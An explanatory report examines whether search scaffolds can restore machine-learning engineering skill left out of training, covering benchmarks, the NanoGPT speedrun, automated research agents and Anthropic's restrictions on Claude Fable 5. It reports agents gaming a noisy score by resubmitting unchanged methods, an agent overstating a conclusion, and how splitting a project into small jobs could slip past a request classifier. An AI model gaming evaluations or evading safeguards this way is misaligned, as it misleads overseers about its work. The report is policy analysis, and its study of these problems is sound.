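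With GPT-4.1 and 2.5 GPU-hours per task, ArchPilot earned medals in 14 of 75 competitions (18.7%), compared with 13 (17.3%) for both AIDE and ML-Master. Its average leaderboard position was also somewhat better, 61% of the way down compared with 65% for ML-Master and 70% for AIDE. All three scaffolds had the same budget, so the study doesn't measure whether ArchPilot could match the others' results with less computation.

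In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 497,056 programs that AIDE had already run. Given a program's code and a description of the data, the model predicts the program's error message, training log and validation score without running it. On new programs for the 17 Lite tasks it had trained on, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models without this training.

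At each step, another model writes four programs, and the scaffold uses the predictions to select one or combine them into one. One version runs the resulting program only if its predicted score is uncertain or would be a new best, which cut execution time by 30–40%, depending on the search policy. The best version reached an average percentile of 55.4 with 5.7 hours of execution per task, while plain AIDE reached 45.4 with 9.9 hours. The averages come from three runs per task and have errors of several points, so the time saved is more certain than the improvement in score.

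The weights of the model that writes the programs don't change, but the predictor has learned from half a million machine learning experiments. Training has therefore restored part of the skill that an exclusion rule withholds, in a second model. A rule that covers only reinforcement learning would permit this, as it would permit ML-Agent's imitation stage. Training the predictor took 43 hours on eight GPUs, although someone had to run all those experiments first. Much of what it learned may be specific to the competitions in its training data. On three tasks left out of its training, its predictions matched only 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the best larger model.

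### A model that starts with weaker operators

Leaving machine learning engineering out of training would weaken the search's operators, because the same model drafts, debugs and improves every program. AIRA2's results include two rough approximations of such a model. In the first, Gemini 3.0 Pro must write each program in a single reply. This setup trails the full scaffold by 5.5 points after three hours but by only 2.3 after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that single-reply operators are inefficient, but that the search mostly compensates given enough time.

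The second stand-in is a weaker model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. In the same scaffold, it trails the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.8 points after three hours, 9.7 after 24 and 7.1 after 72. It needed 24 hours to reach the level the stronger model reached in three. Missing practice probably resembles this case more closely than the first, because it would affect the model's ideas as well as its chances to correct them. But the two models may also differ in general reasoning, so the gap could overstate or understate the effect of leaving out practice.

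The team also fitted a formula to Gemini 3.0 Pro's scores. With N GPUs for t hours, the predicted percentile is

100 · g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log₁₀(2.631t + 1) · log₁₀(4.854N + 1).

By this formula, Gemini 3.0 Pro on eight GPUs would need about 256 hours (roughly 2,050 GPU-hours) to reach the 81.5 that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached in 24 hours (192 GPU-hours). This estimate may be too low, because the team chose a formula that approaches 100 with unlimited time, so it can't show whether scores would level off below that.

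One competition shows the kind of judgement a restricted model might lack. The task was to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, and it was among the 31 in which AIRA with o3 never won a medal. In AIRA2, the model gave its neural network another quantity to predict, and the score got worse. A greedy search would have dropped the idea, but the model read the log and noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the error was still falling. It then trained a larger network for longer, which won a bronze medal, and later revisions won gold. The scaffold can show the log to any model, but the model has to recognise what went wrong. A restricted model might have learned to do this from textbooks, or it might abandon the idea.

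Other weaknesses take less compute to fix. A scaffold can hide the scoring data and share information about known bugs however the model was trained. A less practised model may gain more from both fixes because it probably makes more of the mistakes they prevent, but they may also raise a trained model's score. Extra experiments take far more compute. An AI company could afford 2,050 GPU-hours for a problem that mattered to it, but few individuals could do so routinely.

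## Research tasks that are longer, more specialised or have no score

A Kaggle competition supplies the problem, the data and the metric, while AI researchers usually have to find these themselves. A model trained under an exclusion rule might therefore lack both the engineering skill to get an experiment to run and produce a correct result, and the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running. A search scaffold might restore the engineering skill but not the judgement. Studies of tasks closer to AI research help to distinguish the two, although no developer has reported training any of the models in these studies under an exclusion rule.

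### Repeating known improvements in training GPT-2

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early test of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven research-engineering problems with automatic scores, designed to compare agents with human experts under time limits. The METR task on which AIDE beat nine experts at speeding up GPU code is the same type of problem.

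A later benchmark is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. One of their inventions, the Muon optimiser, later helped to train much larger models.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from the successive records. The agent starts with the code of one record and tries to match the next. If the old record took time t₁, the next human record took t₂ and the agent's program takes t′, the agent recovers a share

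(t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂)

of the human improvement. If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it recovers 50%.

In some runs the agent also got hints about what the human competitors had changed, given as pseudocode (an outline of the new code), a description in plain words, a short paper, or a combination. An agent with a hint doesn't have to come up with the idea, so most of the remaining work is engineering.

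The team tried five search policies, each with the same number of steps and at most 20 hours per run:

| Policy | How it makes new programs |
|---|---|
| Flat | Revises the starting record every time and keeps the best result |
| Tree | Makes one first revision, then three revisions of the best program at each step |
| Forest | Makes three first revisions, then continues like the tree |
| AIDE | Makes three first revisions, then one at a time, with separate repair steps |
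| Multi-AIDE | Works like AIDE, but with three revisions at a time |

Without hints, no combination of model and policy recovered more than 20% of the human improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with hints, recovering 40–43% with pseudocode and up to 46% with all three kinds of hint together. With only the short paper, it recovered 12–25%. DeepSeek R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it introduced bugs when attempting complicated changes.

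The choice of search policy mattered less than the hints. Flat search generally did as well as the other policies when the agent had a single hint or none, although multi-AIDE came first when the team pooled all the runs and discarded extreme results. Search therefore did not supply the missing ideas. Even with the ideas in the prompt, the agents recovered less than half of the improvement, so engineering was also a serious limit for these models.

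Documentation didn't solve the problem either. One record depends on FlexAttention, a software tool that may be newer than the models' training data. When the team gave o3-mini an article explaining the tool with examples, it achieved 6% of that record's improvement, compared with 10% without the article. MLE-STAR had gained from retrieving descriptions and example code, so retrieval seems to help more with established methods than with unfamiliar, complicated ones.

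Research also builds on earlier research. When o3-mini had to continue from its own programs instead of the human records, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second improvement when it started from the human code.

### Newer models on the speedrun

Those results come from models from early 2025, and newer ones do much better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, working for two weeks on another version of the competition, which counts training steps instead of time. Competitors may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, Opus had reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

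The agents also used people's ideas. Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about the project, that the company restarted the agents shortly before publishing because they had lost the record, and had them take up recent human records.

Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, with each run lasting up to eight days on eight H200 GPUs. Plushcap's summary of the study, also titled *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, gives the baseline as 3,290 steps and the best claimed human result as 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run. The 24-hour percentages below follow from the step counts.

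| Model and scaffold | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 41% | 82% |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 24% | 52% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 19% | 36% |

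All of these runs improved considerably after the first day, whereas Brilliantov and colleagues' agents had mostly levelled off on Kaggle tasks within ten hours. The underlying model seems to have mattered much more than the scaffold. Changing Kimi K3's scaffold made a six-point difference, while the models in the table differ by up to 46 points. Luck contributes to all these figures because they come from each model's best runs.

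Plushcap's summary adds that the leading models generally found known techniques rather than fundamentally new methods. Training under an exclusion rule could still include text about those techniques, but the model might lack practice at finding out which of them work together.

### Medical imaging

Tasks in specialised fields test whether search can make up for missing knowledge of the subject. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) ran three search scaffolds, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, on 20 challenges from medical imaging competitions, such as outlining stroke damage in brain scans. Each scaffold used GPT-5 and had 24 hours per challenge on an H100 GPU, along with a script for scoring its own predictions on validation data.

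Most submissions landed in the 0th percentile, but the comparison is stricter than on MLE-bench. Kenia and colleagues compared each agent only with the top ten human entries, or fewer where the leaderboard was shorter. With n human entries and an average rank of r, the percentile is

1 − (r − 1) / n.

An agent that ranks 11th behind ten people gets zero, even if it would have beaten hundreds of other teams. But many of the programs also had poor raw scores. On the stroke task, where 1 means perfect overlap with the true outline, the three agents scored between 0.00 and 0.04, while the human score was 0.79.

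More time gave mixed results. These are average percentiles, with the 24-hour averages for the four challenges calculated from the individual results:

| Scaffold | All 20 challenges, 24 hours | Four challenges, 24 hours | Same four, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 9.1 | 16.5 | 6.3 |
| ML-Master | 4.5 | 0 | 14.5 |
| R&D-Agent | 12.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

Each scaffold apparently ran once per challenge, so AIDE's decline may be chance.

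Kenia and colleagues also tried supplying the missing ideas by giving the agents the first-place team's report for each of ten medical tasks from MLE-bench. The reports explained the method but didn't include the full code. AIDE improved on four tasks, got worse on five and failed on one with or without the report, so a description of the method wasn't enough, as in the speedrun.

According to the paper, the agents struggled because of gaps in both knowledge and engineering. Preparing a three-dimensional scan takes judgement that specialists acquire over years. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, a standard tool for outlining structures in medical images, because they couldn't tell when it was relevant. They mishandled special file formats and images too large to process whole. They also typically used only 10–20% of the GPU's memory and ran one experiment at a time. A scaffold could fix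 some of this. AIRA2 already runs experiments in parallel, and a user could install software for medical file formats. Knowing when a method suits the data is harder to build into a scaffold.

One of Kenia and colleagues' results suggests that the choice of model is important, although they consider it secondary. On the stroke task, replacing GPT-5 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised ML-Master's overlap score from 0.00 to 0.65. This reached only the 25th percentile because the comparison group was so strong. None of the three scaffolds was the kind of coding agent that did so well in Brilliantov and colleagues' study, so current systems may do better on these challenges.

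### Sakana's AI Scientist

The speedrun and the imaging challenges still tell the agent what to improve. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, chooses its own research ideas within a topic and writes a paper about the results. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) divides the first version, from 2024, into four stages:

1. A language model proposes ideas based on a description of the problem and some initial code.
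2. The system writes and runs experiments, revising them in light of the results.
3. It analyses the results and draws figures.
4. It writes the paper.

Lu, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe a further step, in which the system reviews its own paper.

The first version depended on human-written code templates, and its experiments were often short-sighted. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) drops the templates and uses tree search taken from AIDE. A manager program divides the research into stages, and the best programs from the search become the starting points for testing further hypotheses.

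Search can help here with writing and improving the experiments, but an automated reviewer judges the finished paper. In the first version, that reviewer had a balanced accuracy of about 69%, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on papers that deserve acceptance and papers that deserve rejection, so guessing scores 50%. If both rates were 69% and one paper in ten were good, the reviewer would correctly accept 6.9% of all papers and wrongly accept 27.9%, so only about a fifth of the accepted papers would be good. A search that generated more papers and used this reviewer to choose among them would still choose mostly bad ones.

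Sakana AI submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Reviewers who didn't know which papers were AI-generated scored one above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The Decoder reports that people supplied the topic and chose the most promising papers to submit. It also reports that workshops typically accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at main conferences. Sakana AI acknowledged that none of the three papers met its own standard for the main conference.

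One acceptance in three is weak evidence of research ability. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, which is half the usual rate or less, at least one of three would get in 66% of the time. Peer review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, another major conference, which found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. They also mention a more impressive acceptance. The company Intology reports that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025, but people helped prepare that paper, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

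*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), an independent evaluation of the first AI Scientist, found problems at almost every stage. Five of the twelve experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors, and those that ran often gave flawed or misleading results. The system searched the literature by simple keywords and judged several established ideas to be new, including micro-batching, a common way of splitting up training data. Better models have since made the coding errors less common, but a tree search over experiments does not stop the system from choosing an old idea at the start.

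### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly. They had agents write papers on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled as directions in its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

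Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, for six days. It had $3,000 for model calls, additional money for GPUs and full web access. It could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer and to outside reviewing tools.

The agents handled the engineering, including setting up GPU machines, repairing crashes, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. People had to fix one bug in OpenClaw, and they extended the deadline and asked for a clearer rewrite. But the original researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

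The agents failed mostly at choosing what to do next. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up after weak results. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper claiming that no detector using the model's internal workings could beat simpler ones. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

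Both agents could have searched more, since they left over half of their model budget unspent, but a search needs a way to recognise progress. The AI reviewer rejected every draft through about fifteen rounds of revision and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Because all the drafts were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

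Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, adding an outer program that obtained a review whenever the agent stopped early and set it working again. This setup resembles a very simple search scaffold, with a review in place of a score. The agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes over time, but it still made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for larger experiments or for writing.

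Two research questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and it has released the reviews and logs so that others can check its interpretation of the failures.

The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research and development. Fable 5 still led the NanoGPT comparison. If Anthropic set the limit by leaving tasks out of training, that result would be the closest thing yet to a test of an exclusion rule. But the team's description would also fit a filter on certain requests.

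### Alignment research with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research questions that do have a score. They studied ten ways a language model can misbehave, such as deceiving people or flattering a user by agreeing with false beliefs. For each, five agents proposed ways to train the behaviour out of a small model.

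An agent reads a survey of earlier work, writes up a method and trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculates the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score),

and combines the shares by their geometric mean. Shares of 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.4, but 0.8 and 0 give 0, so an agent can't succeed by improving on one benchmark alone. The agents post their methods and scores to a shared forum and build on each other's code for up to 48 hours. Together they carry out a loose kind of evolutionary search.

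The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour and also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each person up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of a long search over a single untested idea as much as any difference between people and AI.

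In a second experiment, which bears more directly on judgement, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. The agents' choices were not very adventurous. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. When an agent can test dozens of variations and keep the best, it seems to matter little who picks the starting point.

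The search itself appears to have helped. On the flattery problem, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the shared forum and 17.1% without it. Removing the initial literature survey cut the result from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the effects are uncertain.

A monitor also caught agents trying to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Any search that selects by a noisy measure is vulnerable to this.

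The contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' study can't come from the underlying model, because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments, and it could do the engineering in each. Chen and colleagues' agents had an evaluator, as AlphaEvolve does, and experiments short enough to repeat many times, so search could make up for a good deal of missing judgement about what to try. In Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended projects, the agents had no signal showing which unfinished line of research deserved another day.

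The evidence on whether search can restore engineering skill is less direct. Opus 4.8 did the engineering in a general-purpose scaffold without an outer search, so a search would have had little to restore. Models in the 2025 studies struggled with the engineering, and search often failed to make up for this even when the agents knew what to build. A frontier model trained under an exclusion rule might still program well enough to avoid those difficulties.

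A score also has to measure the right thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on hard-to-supervise questions may look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A search that optimised for a reviewer's approval could make this worse by favouring work whose errors the reviewer tends to miss. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to misbehaviour that benchmarks or automated audits can measure and expect slower progress on problems that appear only over days of work.

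Within those limits, a search can already do work that AI companies care about. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. If more of it is improving a known score, a search could speed up more of AI research without better judgement from the model.

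## What an exclusion rule would have to cover

A developer who wants to withhold machine learning engineering has to decide how much to forbid. The narrowest rule covers only the environments used in reinforcement learning. A broader one would also cover other training data and what users may do with the finished model. Or the developer could decide that such rules aren't worth their cost and adopt none. The best choice depends on where the skill comes from:

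| Rule | If search makes up for missing training | If the skill has to be trained | If general coding training supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments only | Users recover most of the skill | Withholds some skill, but imitation can restore it | Withholds little |
| Training data and deployment as well | Limits on deployment do most of the work | Limits on data do most of the work | Only the limits on deployment matter |
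| No rule | Gives up only the limits on deployment | Gives up a real brake | Gives up only the limits on deployment |

The narrow rule looks weak in every column. Even if the skill has to be trained, reinforcement learning is only one way to train it. In *MLExpert*, imitating machine learning and scientific work added more medals than reinforcement learning did. The rule would forbid reinforcement learning in an environment like *MLE-Dojo* (2025), which provides 150 training tasks, but it would still allow other models to imitate the runs that the environment is also designed to record.

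Developers can enforce limits on deployment only while a model runs on their own servers, so these limits don't work for models with public weights.

### When search runs become training data

A search scaffold records every program it runs and the score each one earned. A developer can turn these records into training data:

1. A model searches for solutions to many tasks, and an evaluator scores each program.
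2. The developer keeps the runs that scored well.
3. Each useful step becomes an example, with the earlier program and its results as the prompt and the better program as the answer.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model to imitate these answers.
5. The new model replaces the old one in the search and produces better runs for the next round.

The training data for *Frontis-MA1* came partly from such a process. Of its 26,259 imitation examples, 17,245 are complete programs that models drafted independently, and 9,014 are steps from an evolutionary search. When a program worked only after several repairs, the team traced the run back to the step before them and had a language model pick out the useful repairs. The MLExpert team cut off the end of a run if the agent's later submissions were much worse than its best.

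*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes similar training for Agents-A1, a model with 35 billion weights. Teacher models worked on Kaggle-style tasks in a scaffold that grows a tree of programs, based on MLEvolve's design. The team kept the runs with valid and competitive submissions and trimmed the parts where results got worse. Training on search results also works outside machine learning engineering. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026), a model learns from each step along a successful search path and then proposes steps in the same search.

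No step in this loop needs reinforcement learning, so a rule that covered only environments would allow all of it. The loop does need an evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites evidence that models get worse when they train on their own output without an outside signal. In a search, the experiments provide that signal. *Frontis-MA1* presents its work as a step towards recursive self-improvement, which would require each model to improve the process that makes the next one. It doesn't show how many more rounds of the loop would help.

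To close this route, the rule would have to forbid training on any record of machine learning work, regardless of who produced it or why. A developer that trains on its customers' coding sessions would need to find and remove those in which customers trained models. The developer would also have to decide whether its models may help build training environments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that AI systems could design future ones, so a model that had not practiced machine learning might still build the environments in which its successor does.

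### Training during use

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover update a model's weights while it searches. This is training in substance, and the user can save the new weights and use them on other problems. A rule that applied only until the model's release would miss this training.

MLExpert's reinforcement learning also makes it hard to separate using a model from training it. Its training program gives one shared reward to all the decisions the model makes between one experimental result and the next. A crash that the model caused earns −1, a bronze or silver medal about 1 and a gold medal about 2, with a small adjustment for progress since the last valid submission. The weights can change while the run continues, so several versions of the model may contribute to one long attempt.

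A better rule could define training as any change to a model's weights, or to a small set of weights added to it, that depends on examples or scores from machine learning engineering. It would also have to cover helper models, such as the predictor that Ko and colleagues trained on half a million AIDE programs. This definition would not cover notes that a scaffold saves and copies into later prompts. OpenMLE-Evo-Max uses advice distilled from past competitions in this way, and only a limit on deployment could prevent that.

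### Where coding becomes machine learning

Many coding tasks involve some machine learning. These three invented examples come progressively closer to AI research:

| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Repair the data-loading code in a machine learning library | The library's tests pass |
| Train a small classifier to sort customers' emails | Accuracy reaches 90% |
| Improve the training code of a language model within eight GPU-hours | The lower the validation loss, the higher the reward |

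A rule based on subject matter would exclude all three, along with much ordinary programming practice. A rule covering only language models would exclude just the last. But the email task also gives practice at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and a developer could generate thousands like it.

The most workable rule would probably draw the line between the library repair and the email classifier, excluding any task whose reward depends on the performance of a model the agent trained. An auditor could check this by reading the evaluator's code. The task's category is unreliable, since Agents-A1's developers filed their machine learning engineering data under "coding and engineering".

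This test would still miss some relevant practice. Speeding up a GPU kernel doesn't involve training a model, but AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by doing it. Packing circles has nothing to do with AI, but a small model that had practised it in ThetaEvolve got better at improving other programs. The test would also exclude harmless work, such as fitting a sales forecast for a shop.

### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

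The closest real case is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the original system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic announced interventions to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which gives as examples building pretraining pipelines, building systems for training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

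Anthropic already passed flagged biology and cybersecurity requests from Fable 5 to a less capable model and told the user, but the restrictions on AI development would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the model less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of weights. The company expected the restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

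Anthropic wrote that it was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe these risks were.

Critics responded within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would advance while the imbalance of power grew. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports fears that the limits would hold back academic research.

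In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that Anthropic may restrict its model openly. He asks why requests about AI research didn't get the same visible treatment as those about biology, and suspects that the company was protecting its market position. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* distinguishes anger at the secrecy from anger at withholding the best capabilities from AI researchers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic may legitimately stop others from using the model to build frontier models, even if its motives are partly competitive, but doesn't defend hiding the restriction.

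Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a fuller reply that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden safeguards had let it release the model quickly and target requests more narrowly, with few false alarms. Anthropic then made the restriction visible.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that detect requests about frontier language-model development. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly by default get a refusal with a reason, but they can arrange for another model to answer. The card states that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or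 research".

Anthropic restricted the use of a skill but left the skill in the weights, whereas an exclusion rule would keep it out of training. The card's description of the training data does not mention removing machine learning tasks. Fable 5's lead in the NanoGPT comparison is therefore not evidence of how a model would perform under an exclusion rule.

Anthropic could revise its restriction within days and can make exceptions for users it trusts, but anyone who stole the weights would have the full skill. Leaving a skill out of training keeps it out of stolen weights, but the developer then can't quickly restore it for a hospital or a safety researcher.

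Search may also weaken a restriction on use. AIDE divides a project into small programming jobs, and a classifier that checks only one of them may not detect the project's larger purpose. If the classifier flags a request, the user can continue with Opus 4.8, which did all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

### Withholding knowledge of biology

Better experimental evidence on withholding comes from another field. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. A gentler version, used in the last phase of training, had a classifier review the flagged documents and keep the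 harmless ones.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and no better than chance on one form of the test. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science, which took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The filtered models largely resisted this for all 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

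Putting the missing information in the prompt was far more effective. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made them worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the abstracts together.

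For an exclusion rule, the study suggests that a gap can persist in the weights and still matter little once a scaffold supplies the missing material. MLE-STAR's web search works in much the same way when it retrieves suitable models and example code. But there are several differences:

- The filter removed documents, while an exclusion rule removes practice and leaves the textbooks in.
- Each abstract contained the answer. A search scaffold can retrieve a published method, but on a new problem its experiments show only how well each attempt worked.
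- O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Debugging and planning experiments may be more like tendencies, because a model can practise them on many kinds of task.
- Suitable data for retraining is easier to find in machine learning. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for WMDP, the larger collection of datasets and tests that includes their biology material. The Frontis-MA1 project is releasing full data for 1,415 machine learning tasks and preparation scripts for another 4,343.

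The last point suggests that an exclusion rule would be less resistant to retraining than the biology filter was. Cai and colleagues added the skill to an open model in only two days. The study also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence of how a frontier agent would handle tasks it had not practiced in training.

### Limits on compute, tests and research

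A government could also limit the computation available for experiments. This would affect a model that needs many attempts more than it would affect one that chooses its experiments well. By Hambardzumyan and colleagues' formula, Gemini 3.0 Pro in AIRA2 would need more than ten times as much GPU time as the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to reach the same score, so a cap could keep it from reaching that score.

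AI researchers named computation as a possible limit on autonomous AI research in 11 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and data in five. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that better algorithms may need more training compute to yield benefits.

However, some interviewees saw the shortage of computation as an engineering problem that scaling could solve. Searches are also starting to need less computation. Karpathy's autoresearch runs five-minute experiments on one GPU, and a cap on computation low enough to stop it would also stop many students and small companies. Inspectors would struggle to tell a search for better training code from other work on the same chips.

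Testing would show whether a rule had worked, though it would not restrain anyone directly. A developer should test a restricted model in the best scaffold available before claiming success. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, the untrained Qwen3-14B did far better in AIDE than in AIRA, so a developer who tried only AIRA would have badly underestimated the model.

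Such a test goes out of date quickly. Famou-Agent improved greatly within three months while using the same model, and a developer can't recall public weights when a better scaffold appears. Developers could leave a margin for future improvements, like the safety buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed. A company that can release its model only if the score is low has little reason to look hard for a better scaffold, so outsiders should do at least some of the testing.

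A more drastic option is to restrict the research itself. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defines five kinds of Restricted Research:

- better methods for creating frontier models, if they improve capabilities or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use
- training methods that are distributed, decentralised or suited to consumer hardware
- approaches to AI beyond machine learning
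- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international agency would classify each activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and make it available to the agency for review. They would have to prevent Banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. The agency could change the definitions as technology develops.

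The article restricts the work regardless of who or what does it. A scientist, a trained model and an untrained model in a search scaffold would all face the same limits, so it wouldn't matter whether search can replace training. The agency could also settle borderline cases as they arise, which isn't possible with a fixed list of forbidden environments.

But the categories are very broad. A more efficient way to run an existing model could count as Restricted Research, although it might only reduce a company's electricity bill. Enforcement would also mean policing publications and private experiments. The commentary on *Article VIII* acknowledges that such secrecy might violate free speech in the United States. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have tested this, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

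### Buying time, and who pays for it

Supporters of an exclusion rule can argue that it would slow AI self-improvement even if search recovers much of the skill. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement mainly in terms of how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research and how long that gain takes to feed back into further improvement. An exclusion rule could reduce the gain and lengthen the delay.

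In a simplified version, suppose each round multiplies research speed by G and takes τ months. Research speed then doubles every

τ · ln 2 / ln G

months. With G = 1.5 and τ = 6, this is about 10 months. If weaker models reduced G to 1.3 and the extra experiments raised τ to 8, it would be about 21 months. These numbers are invented, and constant growth is unrealistic because improvements may get harder to find, but even partial recovery could leave a large delay.

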